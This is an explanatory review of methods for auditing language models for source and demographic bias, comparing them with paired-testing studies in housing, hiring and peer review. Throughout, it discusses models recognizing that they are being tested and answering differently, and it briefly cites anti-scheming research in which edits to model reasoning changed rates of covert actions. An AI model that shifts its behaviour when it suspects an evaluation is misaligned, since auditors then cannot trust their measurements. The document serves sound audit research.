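Many audits are worded like published bias tests, though few are labeled as tests. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025), a study of gendered pronouns, varied two common features of that wording, an explicit instruction and an explicit mention of gender. The study gave six open-weight models prompts about people with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair. The least test-like version of one prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by the attribute. Another version replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun",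 and two more turned these statements into questions for the model to answer.

For each pair of versions, Gao and Kreiss compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "he", "she" and "they", including their other forms:

shift = ½ × (|change in he| + |change in she| + |change in they|)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one version and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the other. The shift is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, which is the probability that moved from "he" to "they".

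For most models, the shift averaged about 0.5. Mentioning gender had an effect of around 0.6, usually larger than that of adding an instruction, although the instruction had more effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Test-like wording consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the results for "she" varied by model. When Gao and Kreiss reworded two published benchmarks to make gender more prominent, the bias scores changed significantly and in some cases reversed.

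Part of this is because the question changed, since asking for a gendered pronoun calls for a different answer than asking for any word. But a literal reading of that request should favor "he" or "she", and the models moved toward "they". That looks more like learned caution around gender than simply following the prompt.

Gao and Kreiss explicitly decline to call this evaluation awareness. Text that looks like a bias test may have appeared alongside neutral pronouns in the training data, and a model can reproduce that pattern without representing the prompt as a test. The audit score fails to describe ordinary use either way, so the distinction matters mainly for the remedy. If the wording alone produces the shift, searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests will find nothing, and the auditor has to rewrite the prompt.

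This design applies to byline audits more readily than the results do. The auditor can't remove the byline, but can choose whether the instructions draw attention to it. Asking a model to rate an argument "regardless of who wrote it" looks much more like a bias test than simply asking it to rate an argument that has a name in its heading. Running both versions would show how much of the source gap depends on that emphasis. Ratings or probabilities would be better to compare than forced choices, because Gao and Kreiss found that forced choices exaggerated the effect of the wording, much as they exaggerate the effect of a label.

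### Realistic hiring prompts

If test-like wording hides a bias, realistic wording might reveal it. The results of Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, seemed to fit this pattern. The résumés differed only in signals of race or gender, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts also included realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points.

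The gaps favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men in every model that showed a bias. Adding a description of Meta from its careers page widened the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the description's language about diversity was responsible. They removed that language for three commercial models, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

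The realistic prompts may have looked less like tests, but Karvonen and Marks did not measure recognition. The direction of the gaps is also consistent with the opposite explanation, in which recognition creates them, because a model that suspects a discrimination test might overcorrect in favor of the groups such tests usually aim to protect.

Making an audit more realistic also changes the task. The top-10% rule is an instruction about whom to accept, and Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under it, so Karvonen and Marks had to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition. A change in the acceptance rate can change the gap between groups even if the model's preference stays the same.

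Suppose a model scores candidates on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 and lowers the score by 0.3 for names from one group. If the model accepts 98% of the favored group, it accepts 96% of the other, a gap of 2 points. If a stricter standard cuts the favored group's rate to 50%, the other group's rate falls to 38%, a gap of 12 points, even though neither the preference nor the model's recognition of the test has changed.

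The results with written reasoning are also hard to interpret. When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap under Meta's description disappeared. It returned when Karvonen and Marks added the top-10% rule. Reasoning might have let the models recognize the test, and the stricter rule might then have made the prompt more convincing. Alternatively, reasoning might have made the models' decisions more careful, and the rule might have made more of those decisions borderline.

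An auditor could separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of realistic detail by keeping the realistic prompt unchanged and adding only an evaluation note or a neutral sentence. Separating them matters even more for bylines than for names on résumés, because realistic detail can make a source relevant. An editor deciding whether to publish an article has good reason to care who wrote it. If the source gap grows when the prompt describes a newsroom, the model may be doing what the editor wants.

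### Changing or filtering the model's reasoning

Other experiments keep the prompt unchanged and examine what the model writes about being tested. The easiest method is to discard the answers that mention a test and check whether the result changes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) includes such a check on 15 models. The models stated their commitment to a preference more openly when the cue came from the user than when it came from a tool. They also mentioned being evaluated more often when the cue came from the user (2.7% versus 0.9%), so recognizing the test could have inflated the gap in openness. The gap remained after the flagged answers were removed, and it widened noticeably in three models, for instance from 0.215 to 0.241 in Kimi K2.6.

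This is useful evidence against one explanation, but it covers only recognition that the model stated. Discarding answers can also distort the sample, as it did in Loi's German runs. In an attribution audit, a strange pairing of source and argument may be what makes a model suspect a test. Discarding those answers would then remove the pairings where the source gap is likely to be largest.

Researchers can also edit a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. Donnelly and colleagues summarize two studies that did this. In *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. But in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues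 (2025) found that similar edits changed how often models took covert actions.

Both results may be right for the models and behaviors studied. The finding by Knecht and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that every remark about a test signals a distorted answer, but it is weaker evidence about recognition itself. If a model recognizes an audit from the prompt, and this leads it both to mention the audit and to even out its ratings, the ratings may stay even after the remark is deleted because the prompt is still there. Experiments that steer the model's internal activity try to change recognition more directly.

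The editing method would suit a byline audit of a model whose reasoning the auditor can edit. The auditor could take the requests where the model's reasoning mentions a suspected bias test, delete that remark, let the model finish its answer, and compare the rating gaps between sources before and after. A large change would show that the remark itself affects the ratings. If the gaps stayed the same, the model might still be recognizing the test without saying so.

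Models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mention being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this finding to *Models that know how evaluations are designed score safer* (Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues, 2026). The finding may not extend to judgments of sources. But attribution audits are public too, and Loi's exploratory logs are freely available online. A model trained on descriptions of such audits could learn that the same text should get the same score under any name. It might then apply that rule to anything in the same format, and filtering or editing its reasoning would not reveal why its ratings were so even.

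## Paired tests in housing and hiring, and how they are detected

Landlords and employers can also change their behavior when they suspect a test, and researchers have spent decades trying to avoid suspicion. Much of their caution concerns the pair itself, because two similar applicants can make the same landlord or employer suspicious even if neither would alone.

### Trained testers

Turner and James (2015) trace paired testing to community audits in the 1950s, in which pairs of testers made matching inquiries about housing and compared the results. Fair housing groups used the method to enforce the law, and since the late 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has used it about once a decade to measure discrimination nationally.

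Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) ran more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas for the fourth of these national studies, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*. Each test began with a randomly chosen recent advertisement. Two testers matched in gender and age, one white and the other Black, Hispanic or Asian, inquired separately about the home. Both claimed finances that clearly qualified them for it. Each tried to make an appointment by phone or email, asked at the visit which homes were available, and then asked to see them. Each recorded, without consulting the other, how the agent treated them.

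In one rental test, the agent showed the white tester the two-bedroom apartment he had asked for and a one-bedroom apartment. Two hours later, the Hispanic tester visited the same office and heard that nothing was available. Complete refusals were rare. Most testers of every group got an appointment and learned of at least one home, but minority testers generally learned of and saw fewer homes. The table shows how their results differed from those of equally qualified white testers.

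| Testers | Rentals mentioned | Rentals shown | Homes for sale mentioned | Homes for sale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −11.4% | −4.2% | −17.0% | −17.7% |
| Hispanic | −12.5% | −7.5% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Asian | −9.8% | −6.6% | −15.5% | −18.8% |

Two visits can differ by chance, for instance because someone rents the apartment in between. Turner and colleagues therefore emphasize a net measure:

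net measure = share of tests favoring the white tester − share favoring the minority tester

The gross measure, the share of tests that favor only the white tester, counts chance differences as discrimination. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* points out that this measure could be quite large even without any discrimination. The net measure subtracts the share of tests that favor only the minority tester, so it can understate discrimination if agents favored some of those testers deliberately. An auditor can measure chance variation directly in a model by repeating an identical request, which isn't possible with an agent who remembers the first visit.

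The method depends on secrecy. Aranda and Sewell (2015), in *Fair Housing Testing*, warn that housing providers who learned of a study could temporarily change their practices or try harder to identify the testers. Project staff turned away applicants who worked in the housing industry or had immediate family in it, and required the rest to sign a confidentiality agreement. Recruitment messages avoided words such as "testing". Staff also paired outgoing testers with each other and reserved testers with each other.

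The tested attribute also has to be visible. Turner and colleagues had some coders judge each tester's race or ethnicity from a name and a voice recording, and others from a name, a recording and a photograph. Minority testers whom the coders readily identified experienced more discrimination than those whom agents might have taken for white. An attribution audit can fail in the same way if the byline is so inconspicuous that it doesn't influence the model's response. An auditor who makes the byline less noticeable to hide the comparison may therefore reduce the effect the audit is meant to measure.

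Researchers have used the same approach in hiring, sending matched white and minority testers to job interviews. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) summarize the main criticisms. Training can't remove every difference between two people, and testers who know the purpose of the study may act, even unconsciously, in ways that produce the expected result. The expense also limits studies to a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can determine the outcome. The auditor model in Loi's exploratory runs raises a similar concern about tester behavior, because it chose some of the wording that introduced each source.

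### Written applications

A correspondence study avoids the differences between testers by sending written applications from fictitious applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan built theirs from real résumés posted online by job seekers in Boston and Chicago. They removed the names and contact details, and replaced schools and employers so that Boston résumés could be used in Chicago and vice versa. They then assigned names at random. They chose names that were much more common among either white or Black babies in Massachusetts birth records, and surveyed people in Chicago to check whether they associated each name with the expected race. Maurice and Jerome failed this check, although they were distinctively Black names in the records.

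For most advertisements, the researchers selected two stronger and two weaker résumés, and in each pair gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They sent 4,870 résumés to more than 1,300 employers' advertisements in 2001 and 2002, mostly by fax, and counted calls and emails offering an interview. Résumés with white names received a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points, or about 50% more callbacks for white names.

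Because the researchers assigned names at random, the names must have caused the gap in callbacks. But a name may also suggest social class, a problem discussed in the section on names and bylines. A callback is only an early step in hiring, so the gap doesn't measure the difference in job offers or pay.

The study also has a counterpart to the source-by-content interaction, since it varied both the name and the quality of the résumé.

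| Résumé quality | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 points |
| Higher | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 points |

Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the racial gap in callbacks widens with résumé quality. The gap is 4.09 points for higher-quality résumés and 2.31 for lower-quality ones, a difference of 1.78 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points if each callback is treated as independent, so the data are also compatible with no interaction between race and quality. Their alternative measure of quality, based on predicted callbacks, gives a larger interaction of 3.19 points with a standard error of about 2.0, which also falls short of the usual threshold for significance. Nearly 5,000 applications were enough to establish an average gap but not how it varied with the content of the application, which is often what an attribution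 audit most needs to measure.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) used a much larger sample to compare individual companies. The researchers applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 Fortune 500 companies, with each of a company's jobs in a different county. They sent four pairs of applications for each job, and one applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name. Across more than 83,000 applications, Black names reduced the chance of contact within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points.

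Employers contacted 24% of the applicants overall, nearly three times the rate in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. Kline and colleagues take this as a sign that employers found the applicants plausible. The high rate is reassuring but doesn't rule out suspicion, because an employer who suspected a test might have contacted every applicant to be safe.

Here too, men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favored men and others favored women. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. A study of a single company could have found either preference, just as an audit with a single text can find a source gap that reverses with the next text.

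### Signs that give a test away

A single application can arouse suspicion on its own because an invented applicant has no past. An employer who phones a former workplace may find that nobody there remembers the applicant. Bertrand and Mullainathan used invented addresses on real streets and set up voicemail lines with greetings recorded by someone of the appropriate race and gender. The greetings couldn't include a name because several applicants shared each line. In HUD's 2012 study, the testers were real people but needed invented backgrounds. The Urban Institute's *HDS 2012 Raw Data Codebook* (2013) lists the details that coordinators assigned, including an employer's address, years in the job and a reason for moving, such as the return of a tenant whose apartment the tester was subletting.

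Other signs appear only when an employer compares applications. Résumés written from one template may share a layout or wording. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the fonts, layouts and cover letters at random, and never sent the same employer two résumés with the same name. They also removed identifying information from the outgoing faxes, so that employers couldn't see that all four résumés came from the same place (Bertrand and Mullainathan 2003, the earlier working paper).

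Timing can connect applications that otherwise look unrelated. Under the codebook for HUD's study, an advertisement was ineligible if the site had already received two tests of other kinds within two weeks. The codebook does not explain the rule, but it limited how many testers the same agent would meet in a short period.

Few studies measure how often tests are detected. The codebook lists "Detection" as a reason for rejecting a completed test, alongside fabrication and protocol violations, but this category can include only suspicions that reached the study's staff. An employer who suspects an application is fake and ignores it leaves the same record as one who wasn't interested. A model that recognizes a test without mentioning it poses the same problem.

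### Four emails to the same lender

Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021), in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, inferred detection from a change in behavior. They emailed 118 mortgage lenders' employees, posing as couples seeking a loan. Each employee received four emails, a week apart and in random order, two from same-gender couples and two from different-gender couples. The table shows the share of emails that received a personal reply.

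| Email received | Different-gender couples | Same-gender couples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 42.9% | 27.9 points |
| Second | 73.7% | 50.8% | 22.9 points |
| Third | 72.1% | 60.4% | 11.7 points |
| Fourth | 26.2% | 42.9% | −16.7 points |

The gap shrank with each email and reversed on the last. It averaged about 11.4 points over the four rounds, matching the researchers' regression estimate for the full sample. When they excluded all emails from the third and fourth rounds and any second email from a same-gender couple, the estimate rose to 27.2 points.

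Balfe and colleagues argue that a second same-gender couple within a month made the employees suspicious. Suspicious employees could shrink the gap by replying to more same-gender couples or by ignoring everyone. The pattern fits detection, but the researchers had no direct evidence of what any employee suspected, and some employees may just have tired of similar questions. The sample was also small, and the study was originally a pilot.

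The first round avoids these problems because each person had received only one of the study's four emails. Using that round alone left Balfe and colleagues with only 118 emails and a much less precise estimate. Any audit that presents bylines in sequence can make the same check by randomizing their order and comparing the gap on first ratings with the gap on all ratings.

### Published papers submitted again

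Peters and Ceci's (1982) experiment on journals comes closer to an attribution audit, because it changed a text's stated authorship and asked for a judgment of its quality. For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, they took twelve published articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, one from each of twelve leading journals. They replaced the researchers' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. These journals let reviewers see authors' names.

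Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized a resubmission, a detection rate of 8%. But those three readers exposed three of the twelve articles, or 25%. If each reader has an 8% chance of recognizing an article, and an article has about three readers, the chance that at least one of them recognizes it is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. A test is therefore more likely to be detected when several people read it. The same would apply to a manuscript-screening system in which several models read each text and any of them can flag it.

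The other nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight. Sixteen of the 18 reviewers recommended against publication, often citing serious methodological flaws. (A summary of a magazine account of the study, Ceci and Peters (1982), in *Peer Review*, gives thirteen resubmitted articles instead of twelve.)

Every article went out under unknown names, so there was no comparison group with the original authors. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If each of the nine articles had an 80% chance of rejection whoever wrote it, the chance of eight or more rejections would be about 44%. The result shows that articles accepted once could easily be rejected a second time, but it can't show whether that happened because the famous names were gone or because reviewers were inconsistent.

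The second reviewers may also have been right to reject articles that should not have been accepted the first time. Or an article may have seemed less original after two years, even to a reviewer who didn't remember it. The invented institutions are another complication, since the name "Center for Human Potential" suggests a particular kind of organization as well as an obscure one.

The study's size drew criticism too. In *Science fails us again*, the economist Blattman mocked psychologists' willingness to publish results from a sample of 18. Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1982) printed the study with many commentaries by other researchers. The study remains a weak test of prestige, but its detection count is more useful because it shows how many readers recognized material their own journal had already published.

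An attribution audit can easily supply the missing comparison by sending the model the same article under its original byline, an unknown writer's byline and no byline. But the model may identify the real author of a famous article from its text, regardless of the byline.

### A pair or a single application

Researchers who worry about detection can send each employer one application and compare averages across employers. This loses some precision, and how much depends on how often an employer treats two applicants alike.

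Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, provide sample-size calculations for matched designs, using data from an audit of how misdemeanor arrest records affect employment. Their calculations concern McNemar's test, which ignores employers who treat both applicants alike. If *b* employers favor only the first applicant and *c* favor only the second, the test statistic is

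(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, 111 advertisements favored white applicants and 46 favored Black applicants, which gives 65² / 157 = 26.9. The calculation is approximate because most advertisements received four résumés. Only these 157 of the 1,323 advertisements provided information about the direction of the gap. Employers treated applicants equally in the other 1,166, mostly because nobody got a callback.

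An invented example shows what the pair gains. Suppose 1,000 employers each receive two applications. Forty call both applicants, 60 call only the white applicant, 20 call only the Black applicant, and the rest call neither. The callback rates are 10% and 6%, so the gap is 4 points. Its variance is

paired variance = (0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04²) / 1,000

which gives a standard error of 0.9 points. If the same 1,000 employers each receive one application instead, with 500 per group, the variance is

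single variance = (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 500

and the standard error is 1.7 points. Matching the pair's precision would take about 3,700 employers. The advantage comes partly from sending twice as many applications and partly from the 40 employers who called both, since their agreement cancels out differences between employers.

If employers notice the pair, though, the test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In this example, the pair has a larger typical error than single applications once detection removes more than about 1.5 of the 4 points. Shrinkage as severe as Balfe and colleagues found would remove about 2.3. They also cite Weichselbaumer (2015), who found that employers discriminated less against lesbian applicants when they received a matched pair than when they received a single application. Larger samples strengthen the argument for single applications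 because they reduce random error but not the bias from detection.

A pair can also change the result without raising suspicion, because the two applicants compete. An employer with one interview slot might call either applicant if only one applied, so there would be no gap. If both apply, the employer has to choose, and a slight preference can decide every choice. Balfe and colleagues credit the term "induced competition" to Larsen (2020), who found that such effects are more common when there are few other applicants. Competition exaggerates a preference, much as forced choice did in the comparison of human and AI labels, while detection usually hides it. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a moderate gap in a paired study isn't evidence that neither occurred.

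Testing whether a particular employer discriminates requires sending it several applications, because a single callback is almost no evidence either way. *Reasonable Doubt*, a study of detecting discrimination at individual jobs, estimates that among jobs that contact both of two white applicants and neither of two Black applicants, at least 85% discriminate. It also estimates that sending ten applications to every job would identify only 7% to 10% of the discriminating jobs while keeping false accusations below 0.2%. Proving discrimination by one employer can therefore take so many applications that the employer is likely to notice.

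### What carries over to language models

An attribution audit usually tests one particular model, so it resembles the study of a single employer. A person who received thousands of near-identical applications would notice almost immediately, but a model without memory can't compare requests that it receives separately.

| | Employer or landlord | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier applicants | Usually | Only through the conversation or a memory feature |
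| Identical request sent twice | Suspicious | Provides an independent second rating |
| Typical sample | Many people or companies | Many texts and bylines, one model |
| Prior knowledge of the materials | Usually limited to personal reading | Possible for anything in the training data |

The auditor can therefore keep the precision of a paired test without showing the model both versions together. One request attributes an argument to the union, another attributes the same argument to the employers' association, and only the auditor's records link the two. Unlike job applicants, who compete for a limited number of interviews, the two versions don't compete unless the auditor asks the model to choose between them. The company that runs the model might still find the pair in its logs, but the model can't use those logs when it answers.

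Sending the paired versions in separate requests keeps the model from comparing them, but a single request can still look like a test, just as an applicant with no traceable past can. Detection may also be less random with a model than with people. Peters and Ceci's readers differed in what they had read and remembered, so only a few recognized an article. A model that recognizes one template may recognize it in every request, so 10,000 requests built from that template could all be flawed in the same way. Adding templates protects against this better than adding requests.

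Three arrangements give the model back the information that separate requests remove. The most obvious is a shared conversation, as in most of Loi's exploratory runs. Such a sequence can be misleading, because the lenders' replies changed between rounds and the last round alone would have suggested a preference for same-gender couples.

Stored memory can do the same across conversations. Some assistants save information about a user or search old chats, so opening a new chat doesn't necessarily separate two requests. An auditor using an ordinary account may look to the model like a user who keeps submitting the same argument under different names. Turning memory off prevents this, but then the audit tests a different setup from the one many people use. Separate accounts with realistic histories would preserve that setup but require more resources, much as HUD's study required recruiting enough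 testers to keep sending agents new people.

Published test materials are harder to deal with because the model may have learned them in training. Peters and Ceci could rely on reviewers not having read the articles or not remembering them. A model trained on the journals might be able to identify an article, its real authors and even the experiment that resubmitted it under false names. Deleting the conversation or opening a new account would not remove that information from the model.

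## Hiding the comparison from the model

An auditor can keep the model from seeing the same text under two names by giving each byline its own request, mixing the bylines with texts of different quality, or moving the byline to an incidental place such as a file name. These methods leave other signs of a test, though, and they don't all measure the same preference.

### One byline per request

The model receives one text under one byline, with no earlier messages, and returns one rating. The auditor then groups the requests by text and calculates the source gap for each text. Because Germani and Spitale used every statement with every byline, no byline had better statements than another.

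Separate requests also simplify the statistics. Loi notes that the ratings within one exploratory conversation are not independent, so seven of them can't count as seven measurements.

The main cost is the number of requests. If repeated ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of σ, an auditor who wants a 90% chance of detecting a gap of Δ at the 5% significance level needs about

requests per byline = 2σ² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / Δ²

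A pilot by Popov suggested a standard deviation of 0.536 on a 10-point scale. At that standard deviation, detecting a gap of 0.1 points takes about 600 requests per byline, or 150 for each of four documents, and Popov used 152.

Repeating requests gives a more precise estimate for those four documents but no information about others. For a second study, Popov had AI models write 90 texts, then had three models rate each text 12 times under each of eight file names. In GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, a preference between file names that stayed the same across texts explained a little over 60% of the variation the names caused. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, it explained about 18%, and the rest varied with the text. An auditor of Claude Sonnet 5.5 would therefore learn more from adding texts than from adding repetitions.

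A model can treat two bylines differently even if it never sees them together. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. No model had written the sentences, so a set carried no trace of its selector's writing style. Each request contained one set and described it either as the model's own selection or as another language model's.

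The average rating was about 4.9 under the "own" label and 4.5 under the "other" label, regardless of who had really chosen the set. All ten models gave higher ratings under the "own" label. The "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them relative to the ratings the models gave the sets without labels.

When a prompt contains only one byline, the request itself can reveal that it is a test. The label in Chae and colleagues' experiment is a little odd because it credits the model with a selection that appears nowhere earlier in the conversation. A byline can also look suspicious if the task gives no reason for including it, or if the model is asked only for a number.

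### Mixing bylines with texts of different quality

A request with one text can't test comparative decisions, such as choosing between manuscripts or dividing a budget, so a bundle puts several texts in the same request. To disguise the test, the auditor gives each byline a different text, so the model sees four sources with four separate submissions, as it might in ordinary use.

An auditor can learn almost nothing about the bylines' effect on scores from one disguised bundle, because the text with the highest score may simply be the best. The auditor can measure it by balancing the bylines across several bundles. A Graeco-Latin square does this for four bylines, A to D, and texts at four quality levels, from 1 (weakest) to 4 (strongest).

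| Bundle | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B2 | C3 | D4 |
| 2 | B3 | A4 | D1 | C2 |
| 3 | C4 | D3 | A2 | B1 |
| 4 | D2 | C1 | B4 | A3 |

Sorting the same 16 entries by byline and quality makes the balance easier to check. Each cell now gives the entry's position in its bundle.

| Byline | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
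| A | First | Third | Fourth | Second |
| B | Fourth | Second | First | Third |
| C | Second | Fourth | Third | First |
| D | Third | First | Second | Fourth |

Each byline's row is full and contains each position once, so each byline appears once at each quality level and once in each position. Each quality level's column also contains each position once, so no quality level benefits from its place in the list.

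Suppose that texts at the four levels score 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, that being listed first adds 0.04, and that byline A adds 0.05. In the first bundle, A scores 0.49 and D scores 0.70, which looks like a strong preference for D. The averages over all four bundles are

A = (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.04) / 4 + 0.05 = 0.61

D = (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.56

The difference is 0.05, which is exactly A's advantage. Quality and position have canceled out.

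The effects cancel only if they are additive. Suppose instead that being listed first helps only the weakest texts, those at level 1, by 0.08. The only level 1 text in first position belongs to A, so A's average rises by 0.02 even if the model has no preference for A.

One square is also too small to measure the source-by-content interaction. After accounting for the overall average and for differences between bundles, positions, quality levels and bylines, the 16 scores leave three independent comparisons, but the interaction between four bylines and four quality levels requires nine. The auditor can address both problems by using many squares and assigning the bylines to the letters differently each time.

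A disguised bundle may still look like a test if its four submissions always come from one union, one employers' association, one party and one think tank, or if the quality of the texts rises in even steps. Bundles also make the sources compete, as paired job applicants do, so the result measures a preference among those four bylines rather than the effect each would have on a text rated separately.

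### Larger gaps in disguised allocations

Lukk's FairFund-Bench, released in July 2026, uses this square with four racial groups in place of the bylines and four stories of need in place of the quality levels. Lukk asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help with medical bills, rent or education. Only the names indicated race. In a disguised bundle, one person might have lost a job after months of weak sales, while another had lost shifts after a car accident.

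| | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Average race gap | $36 | $121 |
| Average gender gap | $25 | $102 |
| Race bundles split equally (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Gender bundles split equally (median model) | 100% | 28% |

A model that always splits the money equally has a gap of zero, so the $36 comes from exceptions such as Grok 4.20, which split only about a third of the transparent race bundles equally. Even the disguised race gap is small, about 5% of an equal share of $2,500.

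Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate the disparities that models produce when the comparison is less obvious. The dollar figures support this less firmly than they seem to. They are averages of each model's absolute gap, so a random difference in either direction counts as a disparity. Suppose a model has no racial preference, but the amounts it gives two people in a bundle differ for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $800 after stories and positions have balanced out. Each model received 120 disguised race bundles. If these are independent, the expected absolute gap is

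0.80 × $800 / √120 ≈ $58

In transparent bundles, equal splitting removes this random variation along with any preference. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 could therefore be noise. A placebo condition would show how much, but FairFund-Bench doesn't include one.

The direction of the bias also depended on the task. When the models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than white claimants and showed no clear difference for Black claimants.

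### A retest in hiring, lending and triage

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using 12 invented profiles in each field and 40 names that signaled race and gender. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked applications in bundles of four. The study used four kinds of bundle.

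| Bundle | Profiles | Other differences | Bundles tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Identical | Names from four racial groups | 100% |
| Irrelevant detail | Identical | A hobby or neighborhood | 100% |
| Disguised | Four quality levels | Names from four racial groups | 0% |
| Placebo | Four quality levels | Names from one racial group | 0% |

The ties in the first row don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference, since the models tied the hobby and neighborhood bundles just as consistently. The instructions also allowed equal ranks for applications that deserved equal priority, which made a tie the natural answer.

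The hobby bundles also complicate one of Lukk's arguments. In FairFund-Bench, the median model split only 3% of bundles equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the person's need, even though the comparison was transparent. Lukk took this as a sign that equal splitting is specific to race and gender. But the cause of someone's need is arguably relevant to how much help they should receive, and a hobby usually isn't. The models may split money equally whenever the only difference seems irrelevant, as Lukk also allows. Vohra and Ravikiran's result supports this explanation but doesn't settle it, because they tested rankings rather than dollar amounts.

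Forbidding ties wouldn't solve the problem. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed them because a model that has to rank identical applications answers arbitrarily, and position may be the only thing that systematically affects its answer. FairFund-Bench's ranking task treated ties as invalid, but some models still tied the claimants, in 6.8% of transparent race bundles and 0.06% of disguised ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three fields and three answer formats. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the hiring ratings, Black names received 0.047 points more than white names, about half the advantage in FairFund-Bench. Before correction, the 95% confidence interval was 0.002 to 0.092, which excludes zero, so there may be a small advantage. In the original sample of disguised hiring rankings,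 the estimated difference was 0.03 positions in favor of Black applicants, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.20.

Position had a clearer effect. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. In standardized units, this was about twice the largest racial or gender effect in the rankings, although the data aren't enough to establish that it was larger. An auditor who always listed the same byline first would mistake this advantage for a preference between sources, so the balanced square spreads the advantage evenly across bylines.

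The null result is strongest for hiring. After additional rankings brought the total to 750 disguised hiring bundles, an equivalence test ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black applicants. That bound is smaller than the 0.067-position penalty for Asian claimants in FairFund-Bench. In lending and triage, the smallest effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067. The study recovered large planted disparities well, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

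Vohra and Ravikiran did not repeat the dollar allocations, so their results neither confirm nor refute the $121 gap. When they ran Lukk's appeals through their own setup, the rating and ranking estimates had the same signs as in FairFund-Bench, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Something in the appeals may produce the bias. Most of the models also ran with reasoning turned off, and in a small rerun of two models with reasoning on, the rating advantage for Black names nearly disappeared.

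When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models an open question about what a request was for, the models described only 2% of disguised bundles as bias tests, compared with 89% of transparent ones. This suggests that a null result would not be due to a failure to hide the test, but a different version of the question gave much higher figures for the disguised bundles.

When Vohra and Ravikiran reran some of the hiring ratings with reworded instructions, one new wording seemed to put Black applicants at a large disadvantage. The cause was the schedule that assigned names to applications, which was not balanced within this subset. Applications under Black names had already averaged 2.96 with the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those under white names. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording almost disappeared. An auditor who analyzes a subset, or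 drops failed requests, should check that every byline still appears on comparable texts.

### Bylines in file names and data fields

In ordinary use, a source's name often reaches the model incidentally, in a file name, a spreadsheet column or a field that records who submitted something. An audit can put the name there and ask only about the content, which gives the model fewer cues that the request is about the source. The auditor assigns the names at random and compares the results as before.

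In the Agentic Grading experiment in *Value Leakage*, coding agents saw bylines as a column in a data file. Each file contained ten questions with four answers each. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers, but the column credited them to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The agents had to pick the best answer to each question and save their choices in another file. The researchers shuffled the names separately for each question, so an agent unaffected by them would choose each name about 25% of the time. This was not a matched-pair test, because the four answers were different texts.

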